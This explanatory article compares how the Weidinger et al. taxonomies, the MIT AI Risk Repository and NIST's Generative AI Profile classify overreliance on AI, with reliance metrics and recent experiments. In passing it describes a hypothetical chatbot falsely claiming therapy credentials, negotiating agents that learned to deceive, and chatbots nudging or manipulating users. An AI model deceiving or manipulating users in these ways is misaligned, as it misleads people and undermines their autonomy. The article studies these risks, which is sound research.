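# How AI risk taxonomies classify overreliance: the MIT AI Risk Repository, Weidinger et al. and the NIST Generative AI Profile

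## What overreliance is and what a risk taxonomy does with it

Overreliance on AI means accepting or acting on an AI system's output, or depending on the system, more than its reliability warrants. Psychologists and engineers studied the problem in aircraft cockpits long before chatbots existed. Since at least 2021, it has also appeared in risk taxonomies, which researchers, companies and public bodies use to sort the risks of AI into categories. Three of these taxonomies, from the AI laboratory DeepMind, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the US standards agency NIST, place overreliance in the same category as related problems, such as treating a machine as a person or becoming attached to it. The related problems differ between taxonomies, so readers of each will notice different things.

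### The basic terms

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes two forms of overreliance. A user may accept an output that is wrong, or hand over a decision that the system should not be making. The paper's examples include the lawyers who filed a court brief with six case citations that a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) had made up. Overreliance in this sense is a behavior, which makes it different from trust, an attitude. For example, a user in a hurry may rely on a system they hardly trust.

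Under-reliance, the opposite failure, is rejecting or ignoring correct AI output. For example, a doctor under-relies on an AI system if they dismiss its correct diagnosis because it made an error last month. When the rejection comes from a general distrust of algorithms, researchers call it algorithmic aversion. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) warns that under-reliance can do as much harm as overreliance, although researchers have studied it less.

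Automation bias is the tendency to defer too much to an automated system, either by failing to check it or by following it against other evidence. In a standard case, a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because a warning display indicates a fire, even though the other instruments show none. The term is very close in meaning to overreliance. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, define it as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. Overreliance is the act itself, which can also have other causes, such as lack of time or a task beyond the user's competence.

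Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits such as empathy, understanding or a stable identity to a system. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) worry that users may take a chatbot's human-sounding language as a sign of such traits and then expect too much of the chatbot. Anthropomorphism is a belief or a habit of response, so it can lead to overreliance but is not itself overreliance.

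Emotional dependence is attachment to an AI system strong enough to impair a person's choices or relationships, as when someone's self-worth depends on a companion chatbot's approval. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance, a failure of judgement in a particular instance, from "overdependence", a pattern that builds up over long use. Either can occur without the other, and emotional overdependence may displace human company.

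### Errors of omission and commission

Much of the vocabulary of automation bias comes from flight simulator research. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people with and without a computerised aid, and sorted the aided group's mistakes into two kinds. An error of omission occurs when a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. An error of commission occurs when a person follows the aid's recommendation even though their training and other reliable instruments contradict it.

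Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the details in its first study, which matches the 1999 paper in design and figures. Eighty students monitored gauges and a map while using a joystick to track a moving target. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this half that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. Over 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and a wrong directive for six others. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with the aid missed 41% of the unprompted events, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed the wrong directives 65% of the time.

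The aided students followed the aid's directives even though infallible gauges were on the same screen. Blind faith in the machine does not explain this very well, because on average they thought the directives were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. The aided students still did better overall. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for the unaided students, because the aid helped on the many events where it worked. Overreliance can therefore occur even when an aid has a net benefit, so average performance alone will not reveal it.

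These participants were undergraduates earning course credit on a simple simulation, but Aviation Today also describes trials with pilots. Nearly all of the pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire message. Afterwards, they wrote on a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an article on the ethics of high-stakes decisions, distinguishes two forms of automation bias behind commission errors. In the weak form, the user never consults contrary evidence that is within easy reach. In the strong form, the user knows of the evidence and still follows the system. A reminder to check other evidence might prevent the weak form, but it would do little for a user who has already seen that evidence.

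### A worked example

Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts 95 of the answers, of which 78 are right and 17 wrong.

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer is right | 78 | 2 | 80 |
| AI answer is wrong | 17 | 3 | 20 |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts, here 17 of 20, or 85%. The under-reliance rate is the share of right answers that the user rejects, here 2 of 80, or 2.5%. Ibrahim and colleagues note that researchers often measure reliance on good and bad outputs separately.

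Overreliance and under-reliance rates need to be read together, because a user who rejects every answer has an overreliance rate of zero but gets no use out of the system. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 participants in which adding an explanation to a language model's answer made people more likely to rely on the answer whether it was right or wrong, so under-reliance fell while overreliance rose. Clickable sources raised reliance on right answers and lowered it on wrong ones.

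Whether the user in the example is overrelying depends on the test. No acceptance rate is the agreed norm, and *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several tests in current use. Under one, reliance is excessive when the acceptance rate exceeds the system's accuracy. The user is overrelying by this test, because they accept 95% of answers from a system that is 80% accurate. Under another, reliance is excessive when people accept wrong answers more often than right ones. The user accepts 85% of the wrong answers and 97.5% of the right ones, so this test does not count them as overrelying.

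The table also leaves out what the user would have answered alone, which changes the figures a great deal. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and the user gets 76 of them right unaided. The AI is wrong on 8 of those 76, and the user abandons 5 correct answers to follow it. The other 12 wrong answers that the user accepts are mistakes the user had already made alone. On the 80 questions where the AI is right, the user starts out wrong on 12 and corrects 10 of them. The user and the AI therefore disagree at first on 20 questions.

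Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, give a formula for over-reliance that counts correct answers abandoned as a share of all initial disagreements, which here is 5 of 20, or 25%. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, counts them as a share of all initially correct answers, which here is 5 of 76, or 6.6%. The same person's answers therefore give an overreliance rate of 85%, 25% or 6.6%, depending on the formula. This user also ends with 81 correct answers, five more than alone. The teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* had a rate of 1.7%, but comparing that with an 85% from another study would not show that they were fifty times as careful.

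All these measures require an AI answer that the user can accept or reject, so they miss errors of omission, in which the system produced nothing when it should have. They also don't measure emotional dependence. A person might check every factual claim a chatbot makes, and so score zero for overreliance, but still give up friends for its company. Companionship and advice about a marriage have no correct answer to score against. For such uses, Ibrahim and colleagues propose looking at outcomes instead, with surveys of mood and well-being and follow-up days or weeks later. Overreliance on factual answers and emotional dependence therefore require different evidence, even where a taxonomy puts them under a single heading.

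### What a risk taxonomy is for

People use a risk taxonomy to decide which risks to look for. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the main uses: a developer can use the categories as a checklist before releasing a product, an auditor can build a test plan around them, and a researcher can compare studies that would otherwise use incompatible terms. In each case the boundaries between categories matter. If "overreliance" includes attachment, a company that has measured how often its customers accept wrong answers may mark the whole category as checked and never look into attachment. When the two are separate categories, there is a risk that nobody asks whether attachment makes customers less inclined to check answers.

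A taxonomy can sort risks by cause or by harm, and the MIT AI Risk Repository does both. Its Causal Taxonomy classifies a risk by the entity that causes it (human, AI or other), whether the outcome was intended, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Its Domain Taxonomy classifies the same risk by the type of hazard or harm, such as discrimination or misinformation. The fabricated citations would belong under false information, overreliance or both in a sort by harm. Their cause is unintentional and comes after deployment, but the entity is debatable because a language model produced the citations and lawyers failed to check them.

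Sorting risks by cause helps in deciding who should act. Slattery and the MIT team suggest training requirements for risks caused by human decisions and technical standards for risks caused by the AI system. Overreliance fits this division poorly because it requires both a system that errs and a person who accepts the error. The MIT team acknowledges that many risks emerge from the interaction between people and AI, and that its scheme simplifies this. Weidinger and colleagues also treat a risk's origin as an imperfect guide to its remedy.

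The other difficulty is naming. Psychologists speak of "jingle jangle" fallacies when people use one name for different things or different names for one thing, and Slattery and colleagues find both among AI risks. In their example, "privacy" refers in one framework to a model leaking sensitive training data and in another to freedom from government surveillance. Similarly, the three percentages in the worked example are all called overreliance, although they measure different things. Closely related risks can also have different names, such as "emotional overdependence" in Ibrahim and colleagues' work and "emotional entanglement" in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), and someone searching for either phrase would miss the other.

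### The three documents

Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, published their report in December 2021 and a conference version in 2022. They wanted to help organisations working on language models make responsible decisions, to inform public debate and to guide work on mitigation. The report sets out 21 risks in six areas, one of which is "Human-Computer Interaction Harms". It is a research paper with no official force. The authors call it a starting point and a snapshot of what they could see between autumn 2020 and summer 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

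The MIT AI Risk Repository began in 2024 as an attempt to combine the many competing lists of AI risks into one database. The version in the accompanying paper, published in the journal *Patterns* in 2026, contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Slattery and colleagues keep adding to the database and offer it as a common reference for companies, regulators, auditors and researchers. Overreliance falls under subdomain 5.1, "Overreliance and unsafe use". The repository does not record how likely or severe a risk is, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way.

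The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its Generative AI Profile in July 2024 under an executive order of President Biden. The profile is a companion to the agency's general AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, which is voluntary. It defines 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and suggests actions for managing them. Overreliance comes under the risk called "Human-AI Configuration". NIST limited the profile to risks for which it saw empirical evidence at the time and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems.

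## Weidinger et al.: harms from treating a language model as human-like

Weidinger et al. call one of the six risk areas in their 2021 report "Human-Computer Interaction Harms" and define it as harms that arise when users trust a language model too much or treat it as human-like. The area covers conversational agents, meaning chatbots and voice assistants. Most of these products did not yet run on language models, but Weidinger et al. expected language models to make them much more capable and to make talking to them feel more like talking to a person.

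### From human-like language to harm

The entry on overreliance is titled "Anthropomorphising systems can lead to overreliance or unsafe use". Natural language is primarily a human way of communicating, so someone who converses with a system may come to think of it as human-like. Its fluent language leads them to infer other human traits, such as empathy, rational reasoning or a stable identity. They then overestimate what the system can do and trust it too much. Harm follows when they rely on it in a situation it cannot handle.

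In one of Weidinger and colleagues' examples of such harm, a user turns to a chatbot for psychotherapy. In another, a user tries it on a task it is unsuited to and is disappointed, which they count as a psychological harm. Users may also yield effective control by trusting the system "blindly" and acting on its output without reflection, so that a factual error causes harm that proper oversight would have prevented. Not all of these examples are overreliance, since a disappointed user has found the system worse than it seemed and will probably rely on it less afterwards.

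Weidinger et al. illustrate the risk with an invented exchange in which an anxious user asks for a therapist or a friend and the system claims to be a fully qualified practitioner of cognitive behavioural therapy. The example is not ideal because the reply is a lie about credentials, which a reader could also believe on a static web page. The example therefore shows little about the effect of human-like conversation.

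Weidinger et al. refer to "mindless" anthropomorphism, in which people respond socially to a human-like chatbot even though they know it is not human. For example, someone might thank a chatbot or soften a complaint to it. If the effect works this way, a notice telling users that they are talking to an AI may do little good, because they already know.

Anthropomorphism may also shift accountability from the developer to the system, because people may hold a system responsible for what it does if it seems to have intentions and agency. This can happen without overreliance, as when a person blames a chatbot for bad advice they never followed.

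### Privacy, manipulation and stereotypes

The report's next entry covers private information that people may reveal in conversation, such as thoughts, opinions and emotions that would otherwise be hard to obtain. A company could use this information for surveillance or to build addictive applications. Weidinger and colleagues offer two contrasting explanations for why people would confide in a chatbot. People may trust a human-like system as they would another person, but they may also open up because it is not a person and so will not judge them. Alison Darcy, the founder of the mental health company Woebot, argued that the stigma disappears when no human is involved.

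The same entry covers nudging and manipulation. Without the user noticing, a chatbot could steer a conversation towards revealing topics or influence what someone believes by the way it frames a question. As evidence, Weidinger et al. cite an experiment in which two AI agents negotiated in natural language and learned to deceive, although nobody had designed them to. Because the agents were negotiating with each other, the experiment doesn't show how well such tactics work on people.

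The remaining entry is about stereotypes. A voice assistant with a woman's name and voice presents the role of assistant as a female one. One study cited in the paper found that all five voice assistants it examined in South Korea had female voices and described themselves as beautiful. A name, a dialect or a product description can imply an ethnic identity in the same way. This harm does not depend on the user's trust, since someone who never believes the assistant still hears a submissive female voice. All the entries involve a human-like presentation, and overreliance is only one of the harms that may result from it.

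### From three risks to four, and what "observed" means

The 2021 report lists three risks in this area. The conference version, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), lists four because it separates obtaining private information from nudging, deception and manipulation. The MIT team later took the conference version as a starting point.

Both versions mark each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". In 2021 an observed risk was a well-documented problem that needed a mitigation strategy, while an anticipated one needed further analysis of how likely it was and under what circumstances. The 2022 version defines the terms more tightly. An observed risk is one that researchers have already found evidence of in language models, and an anticipated risk is one that has not yet appeared but seems likely enough to merit attention. Both versions mark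 overreliance as "anticipated", and the stereotype risk is the only one in the area marked "observed".

The "observed" label on the stereotype risk is generous by the 2022 definition. The evidence for that risk comes largely from commercial voice assistants, and Weidinger et al. wrote in 2021 that most such products did not use language models. The evidence on overreliance also came from other technologies, but that risk was labelled only "anticipated". The labels probably differ because anyone can hear whether an assistant has a female voice, while finding overreliance requires watching what users do. "Anticipated" therefore reflects the research available before ChatGPT and does not mean that the risk is remote or mild.

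The labels also affected how much space each risk received. In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues discuss evidence and mitigation for observed risks but only outline the anticipated ones, so their discussion of overreliance shrinks to one paragraph, which no longer mentions psychotherapy or disappointment. The passage on mindless anthropomorphism moves to the entry on manipulation, and the overreliance entry quotes Google's People and AI Research group on what happens "when users confuse an AI with a human being". Someone who reads only that entry could easily conclude that overreliance is a problem of confused users, which Weidinger and colleagues had expressly denied in their 2021 report.

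### The evidence available in 2021

The main support for the link between human-likeness and trust was a website experiment by Kim and Sundar (2012). *Anthropomorphism of computers* asked whether people who treat computers as human do so from conscious belief or unthinking habit. Kim and Sundar varied whether a health website included a human-like agent and how interactive the site was. They found evidence of unthinking habit, with implications for how credible users judged the information to be. Weidinger and colleagues cite the study as showing that people give more credibility to information from more human-like chatbots. That goes beyond what the study tested, since participants used a website, at a time when chatbots could not yet hold an open conversation.

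For the privacy risk, Weidinger et al. cite a 2019 experiment by Ischen and colleagues in which people disclosed more private information to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one. They were also more likely to follow the human-like chatbot's recommendations, apparently because they saw it as more human and worried less about privacy. The human-like chatbot had no such advantage over an ordinary website. Participants rated the two as equally human-like, which raises some doubt about what the ratings were measuring.

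Neither experiment tested whether people accept wrong answers from a human-like system, and neither used a large language model. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledged this gap, describing research on human interaction with powerful language agents as "sparse" and asking for more.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Later research supports the argument only in part. *Personality over Precision* (November 2025) reported that earlier work had linked human-likeness with trust and acceptance, but that how this leads to overtrust was still unknown.

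The largest test is by Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. They first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. About 68% found it at least somewhat human-like, and 75% rated it as conscious. But when the researchers asked open questions about what had made it seem human or not, participants mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), its grasp of their point of view (24%) and its response speed (23%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. This fits the idea of mindless anthropomorphism fairly well, because people readily rated the model as having human traits that they did not raise themselves.

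In the second study, 2,400 people in six countries talked to versions of the chatbot that differed in design and sociability. The most human-like version had a human name and emoji, an informal tone, varying response times and a warm manner, and it asked social follow-up questions. The least human-like had a robot emoji and kept to the facts. The most human-like version scored 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale. Participants then played a trust game for real stakes, deciding how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. People who had used these two versions entrusted almost the same amount, differing by 0.002 standard deviations. A further test ruled out a difference as large as 0.2 standard deviations, the smallest that the researchers considered of interest.

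Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also have a plausible explanation for the null result. The human-like design did not change how competent or intelligent people thought the chatbot was. In terms of the 2021 argument, users saw the system as more human but did not infer greater ability from that, so they had no new reason to trust it. They did write more to it, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

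Some countries differed from the average. In Brazil the human-like designs raised people's stated trust and their wish to use the AI again, while in Japan one of the designs lowered both. With about 100 people per version in each country, these differences are more leads for further research than findings. The conversations were also short, in text and about harmless topics, which limits how far the results apply to Weidinger et al.'s examples. The researchers note that people seeking medical advice or emotional support might react differently. All four researchers did the work at Google, which sells chatbots. The trust game also does not measure overreliance, because it contains no wrong answer to accept.

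In finance, where the stakes are higher, the results look more like what Weidinger and colleagues predicted. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people use a financial advice system with various human-like designs. Those who saw the system as more human-like had more confidence in its competence and felt more warmth towards it, and these in turn were linked to seeing less risk in following its advice. Among people who knew little about finance, perceived human-likeness went with lower perceived risk by way of confidence in the system's competence, while among the knowledgeable it went with higher perceived risk. If this holds up, human-like design is most hazardous for the people least able to spot bad advice. However, the analysis is based on how human-like each participant found the system, not on which design they saw. People inclined to trust chatbots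 may also tend to see them as human, so the study can't show that one causes the other.

Some human-like behaviour puts people off. In a US sample, *CompanionSim* (2026) found that people rated simulated chatbots that behaved like companions as slightly less likable (β = −0.08) and had less confidence in their competence (β = −0.13). The loss of confidence was larger among older participants (β = −0.19), and claims about a relationship with the user had the most consistent negative effects. People also had less confidence in a chatbot when it said it was an AI. A company that wants to reduce trust could use either result, so "human-like" seems too broad a category for predicting what users will do.

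Only one of these experiments measured overreliance itself. In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a warm or a neutral chatbot, which gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. They could check elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed more with the warm version than with the neutral one. Some people always checked and others never did, and whether they checked depended mostly on attitudes they already held, such as trust in chatbots.

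This last result is the best evidence for the 2021 argument, though it comes from six trivia questions at ten pence each, and warmth is only one part of seeming human. It is consistent with the null result in the trust game, because reliance can change when trust does not. The researchers suspect that warmth made people less certain of their own answers. If so, a human-like manner can lead to overreliance without first convincing people that the system is capable, which is a different mechanism from the one Weidinger and colleagues described.

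### Overreliance on systems that do not seem human

People also rely too much on machines that do not seem human. Skitka's students followed incorrect directives from a plain automated aid, and the pilots who shut down a healthy engine were responding to a warning message. A belief that the equipment had empathy or a stable identity is unlikely to explain either case.

The definition of the 2021 category is broad enough to include such cases, because it covers users who trust a model too much *or* treat it as human-like, but the list of risks under it names anthropomorphism as the only route to overreliance. In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues mention another route, though in a background passage on the size of models. They write that as a model gets better at some tasks, users may start to believe misinformation it gives them in others. That seems more pressing now that chatbots are right much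 more often than they were in 2021.

The omission matters for anyone using the category as a checklist. For the area as a whole, Weidinger et al. suggest penalising or filtering certain outputs, such as a chatbot's references to its "self", and designing products carefully. A developer could remove the name, the first person and the friendly tone and consider overreliance dealt with, but these changes would not help a user who accepts a wrong answer because the previous fifty were right.

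### The 2023 revision

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) combined earlier taxonomies, including their own, into one list to survey which risks had tests. The list again has six areas, but "Human Autonomy & Integrity Harms" replaces "Human-Computer Interaction Harms". The new area covers systems that compromise human agency or circumvent meaningful human control. It includes overreliance, which has a different meaning than it had in the first report two years earlier.

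| | 2021 report | 2022 paper | 2023 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Human-Computer Interaction Harms | Human-Computer Interaction Harms | Human Autonomy & Integrity Harms |
| Overreliance | Anticipated; results from anthropomorphism | Anticipated; results from anthropomorphism | Emotional or material dependence, whatever the cause |
| Obtaining private information | Anticipated; shares an entry with manipulation | Anticipated; separate entry | No separate entry; privacy is in another area |
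| Nudging and manipulation | Anticipated; shares an entry with privacy | Anticipated; separate entry | "Persuasion and manipulation", with a real-world example |
| Stereotypes from a persona | Observed | Observed | No separate entry; stereotypes are in another area |

Weidinger and colleagues now define overreliance as "causing people to become emotionally or materially dependent on the model". Their example, which they mark as hypothetical, is the loss of skills such as critical thinking through excessive use. Human-like cues no longer appear in the taxonomy's account of overreliance. They appear only in a passage on user testing, as one possible cause of "overtrust", which is mentioned alongside overreliance as a separate topic to study.

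The new definition avoids the earlier problem, because a person can become dependent on a system that does not seem human. But it no longer clearly covers a single mistake, such as that of the lawyers who filed invented citations. They accepted false output once, which does not require dependence. Their case would fit more easily under the 2023 list's misinformation harms, which concern false information that leads people to false beliefs. The definition also leaves out how reliable the system is, so it could include someone who loses a skill by depending on a tool that is always right.

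The 2021 version therefore directs developers' attention to a chatbot's manner, while the 2023 version directs it to the effects of long use. Tests for those effects were rare. Weidinger et al. surveyed the evaluations available up to October 2023 and found that human autonomy and integrity was one of the three areas where coverage was most lacking.

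## How the MIT repository built subdomain 5.1 and what it contains

The MIT team needed one set of categories for hundreds of risks that others had described in their own terms. It started with Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 taxonomy and revised it until the risks fit. The team put most of the human-computer interaction harms in subdomain 5.1, "Overreliance and unsafe use". It dropped anthropomorphism from the category's name, although many of the risks in it still concern AI systems that seem human.

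### Best-fit framework synthesis

The team used a method called best-fit framework synthesis. Reviewers collect the published frameworks on a subject, choose the one that best suits their purpose, and try to sort all their material into it. They look for common themes in whatever doesn't fit, add or change categories to include those themes, and sort again until the framework covers all the relevant material. This is quicker than building categories from scratch and less rigid than forcing everything into an existing scheme.

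Slattery and colleagues chose the 2022 paper because it and its companion papers were among the most cited in their review, its categories were unusually comprehensive, and Weidinger's group had already revised it over several publications. None of these reasons is specific to overreliance. A framework can be a sensible choice overall and still cover some risks thinly, and the 2022 paper gives overreliance only one paragraph.

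The starting framework also shapes the result. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that it acts as a "lens" that may distance the synthesis from the views in the original papers. To limit this, they sorted each risk by the exact wording of its source and tried not to guess at the intended meaning. This leaves less room for interpretation in the sorting, but the categories still come from Weidinger et al. A team that had started from research on cockpit automation might well have made separate categories for errors of omission and commission.

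The team supplemented the 2022 text in its sorting rules with matching descriptions from the 2021 report and the 2023 revision. The current definition of 5.1 includes both the anthropomorphism described in the 2021 report and the dependence described in the 2023 revision.

### Three labels for one category

The category began as "Anthropomorphizing systems can lead to overreliance and unsafe use", one of four entries in Weidinger and colleagues' area. Alexander Saeri of the MIT team sorted a first batch of 100 risks and discussed the results with Slattery. They renamed the category "Overreliance on AI, unsafe use, and loss of social connection" and added a new one, "Delegating essential decisions to AI, causing loss of skills, autonomy, or meaning". The area no longer had separate entries on private information, manipulation or stereotypes.

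Saeri sorted another 100 risks, bringing the total to 200 of the original 777, and the team shortened the two labels to "Overreliance and unsafe use" and "Loss of human agency and autonomy". One aim of the changes at this stage was to make the labels suit AI systems other than language models. Saeri then sorted the remaining 577 risks, and the team wrote the definitions. The name of 5.1 did not change during this work and has not changed since, although the database has more than doubled in size.

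The original label named anthropomorphism as a cause of overreliance, while the final one names only the outcome. This suits a taxonomy of harms and removes the suggestion that only human-like systems invite overreliance. But the Causal Taxonomy does not record why a person relied too much either, so a product designer cannot use it to separate overreliance caused by a chatbot's friendly manner from overreliance caused by a long run of correct answers.

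### The definition clause by clause

The definition on the repository's main web page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, starts with users "anthropomorphizing, trusting, or relying on AI systems". These are a belief, an attitude and a behavior, and the "or" means any one is enough. A pilot who obeys a plain warning message therefore qualifies, which was doubtful under the 2022 entry. But the clause sets no threshold, so read literally it includes someone who relies on a system only as much as its capabilities justify. The longer description in the paper's supplement is better on this point because it refers to trust or reliance beyond a system's actual capabilities.

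The description then lists the results, which are "emotional or material dependence" and inappropriate relationships with AI systems or expectations of them. The phrase about dependence closely follows the 2023 revision and fits the lawyers who filed invented citations just as badly. Those lawyers belong under inappropriate expectations, because they expected a language model to supply real cases.

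The definition also covers malicious actors, who can exploit people's trust to harvest personal information or manipulate them. This is narrower than the entries on private information and manipulation in Weidinger et al., from which it derives. Weidinger et al. also worried about companies that build addictive applications and systems that learn to deceive without being designed to, and the term "malicious actors" doesn't describe either very well.

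The same sentence covers harm from inappropriate use in critical situations, such as a medical emergency. This is the "unsafe use" in the subdomain's label. In the supplement's example, a person in a mental health crisis seeks psychotherapy from an AI they have formed a connection with, and the AI gives insensitive or destructive advice. The 2021 report has a similar psychotherapy case.

Finally, overreliance can "compromise autonomy and weaken social ties". The mention of social ties keeps the "loss of social connection" that the team cut from the label. In the supplement, Slattery and colleagues describe people who withdraw from human relationships as AI gets better at simulating them, and who suffer because reciprocal relationships matter to well-being. A safety team that reads only the label, perhaps in a spreadsheet of 24 subdomains, will probably not realize that the definition covers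 emotional dependence.

### Borders with other subdomains

Slattery and colleagues accept that a risk can span several domains, but they file each one under the single most relevant subdomain. A user who looks only at 5.1 will therefore miss related risks filed under other subdomains.

Subdomain 5.1 is hardest to distinguish from 5.2, which covers people who delegate key decisions to AI and systems whose decisions reduce human control. People may feel disempowered or become "cognitively enfeebled" as a result. Ibrahim and colleagues count undue delegation as a form of overreliance, so their definition spans both subdomains. One of their examples, a programmer who accepts AI-written code that contains security vulnerabilities, belongs in 5.1. If the programmer leaves every security decision to the AI and gradually loses the ability to make them, 5.2 fits better. The word "autonomy" appears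 in both definitions, so it doesn't help separate them.

Subdomain 3.1, "False or misleading information", covers AI systems that inadvertently produce falsehoods and the harm to people who act on them. Many cases of overreliance involve a false output and a person who accepts it. Whether such a case goes into 3.1 or 5.1 depends largely on whether the source emphasises the output or the person's acceptance of it.

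Subdomain 4.3 covers fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, so it overlaps with the clause in 5.1 about exploited trust. A swindler who uses a companion chatbot to gain someone's trust and steal their savings would fit both. The supplement's description of 4.3 also includes students who regularly and inappropriately rely on AI for their schoolwork, because it treats this as cheating. The paper numbers the fraud subdomain 4.3, but the website numbers it 4.2 and uses 4.3 for cyberattacks and weapons.

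Other subdomains also contain related material. The description of subdomain 2.1, on privacy, includes systems that exploit users' trust to obtain private information. Subdomain 3.2 includes overreliance on personalised AI news sources as a cause of a splintering sense of shared reality. Subdomain 7.4 covers mistrust of systems that people cannot understand, which may lead to under-reliance.

### The records filed under 5.1

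PromptRiskDB, an unofficial site built from the public data, counts 53 records under 5.1 and displays 50 of them. Fourteen of the 50 come from *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report by Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, and nine come from three papers by Weidinger and colleagues. Google DeepMind researchers led all four works, which together account for 46% of the displayed records. The site is incomplete, since the 50 records come from 19 documents and Slattery and colleagues mark 24 as containing a 5.1 risk. Even so, much of the subdomain clearly reflects how one laboratory thinks about the problem. The Weidinger records are also partly circular as evidence of what the literature discusses, because Slattery and colleagues built the category from the same papers.

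The MIT team may have classified Weidinger and colleagues' stereotype risk differently for the 2021 and 2022 papers. PromptRiskDB lists four records from each paper under 5.1. If the team recorded the general description of the area as well as each risk, the 2021 report would supply exactly four records, including stereotypes, but the 2022 paper would supply five, and one of them would be filed elsewhere. That one is most likely stereotypes, because subdomain 1.1 covers misrepresentation and the definition of 5.1 does not mention it. This is a guess, because the list does not give record titles.

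The individual records show how broad the subdomain is. PromptRiskDB's *Overreliance* record reproduces a passage from Gabriel and colleagues, who treat overreliance as a subcategory of anthropomorphism. Users who have faith in an assistant's emotional abilities may bring it their mental health problems. The assistant can imitate a professional's sensitivity most of the time, but it may fail at a bad moment, for instance by giving false information to someone in crisis who has no other support. The MIT team labels the cause as human and unintentional. That label is defensible, but "AI" would also have been reasonable, because the harm in this passage begins with the assistant's bad reply.

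Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, come closer to the research on automation. In the passage that PromptRiskDB reproduces, they say that excessive trust leads to overreliance and then to automation bias. They consider the danger greatest for users who lack the expertise to examine an answer, because language models can produce plausible but incorrect explanations of what they did. They cite Skitka's 1999 experiment for errors of omission and commission, but they use omission to mean choosing not to verify an answer the model gave. They leave out the failure Skitka studied, in which the aid gives no warning.

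IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* contributes an entry on both over-reliance and under-reliance, which PromptRiskDB reproduces. The definition of 5.1 does not cover under-reliance. The MIT team probably kept the two together because IBM had. IBM classes the entry as an output risk, under "value alignment", which suggests changing the model, while the MIT team names a human as the cause, which suggests changing how people use it.

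### What the percentages show

Slattery and colleagues first published the repository in August 2024, and the 2026 version has more than twice as many risks.

| | August 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks in the whole database | 777 | 1,725 |
| Share of risks in 5.1 | 5% | 4% |
| Share of documents with a 5.1 risk | 24% | 33% |
| Entity: human | 32% | 45% |
| Entity: AI | 26% | 23% |
| Entity: other or ambiguous | 42% | 32% |
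| Intent: unintentional | 48% | 58% |
| Timing: post-deployment | 97% | 88% |

A third of the documents now include a risk of this kind, up from a quarter, while its share of all risks has barely changed. These figures measure how often risk frameworks mention overreliance, not how often it happens. They also depend on how finely a document divides its material, as the 14 records from Gabriel and colleagues show.

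The percentages are based on few records. The 2026 percentages are consistent with a total of about 60 records, of which 27 would have a human cause, 14 an AI cause and 19 no clear cause of either kind. The 2024 percentages are consistent with about 31 records, with 10 human, 8 AI and 13 other. If the team kept its earlier labels, 17 of the 29 newer records have a human cause. This is a shift in emphasis towards human causes, although a single long document could account for much of it.

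In 2024 Slattery and colleagues noted that the literature attributed the risks in 5.1 to both people and AI, and to both intentional and unintentional action. By contrast, 94% of the risks in 3.1 had an AI cause and 87% of those in 4.3 had a human one. The team suggested that writers may be less consistent about risks like overreliance, or that the risks themselves may be more complex. The second explanation seems more likely here, because a scheme that allows only one entity per risk will split cases that involve both a person and an AI between "human", "AI" and "other", even if every writer describes them the same way.

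The definition of subdomain 5.1 mentions malicious actors, yet in the 2024 figures no record there combined a human cause with intentional action. The intentional risks, 19% of the total, had an AI cause or an unclear one. The team presumably filed most deliberate exploitation by people under the domain for malicious actors.

The label "human" is also ambiguous in this subdomain, because the Causal Taxonomy does not separate the user who trusts too much from the developer who gave the product a warm personality. A regulator who follows the team's suggestion of training requirements for human-caused risks might require training for users when it would be better to regulate the product's design.

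### How reliable the sorting is

Three members of the team sorted the risks, each working alone and discussing a risk with the others where that seemed useful. When the team chose which documents to include, two screeners agreed on 21 of 23 articles in a calibration round. No comparable figure exists for whether two people would put the same risk in 5.1, and the team has not tested this with outsiders. Disagreement over 5.1 seems likely, given the borders described above. Of the 1,725 risks, 219 are not placed in the Domain Taxonomy.

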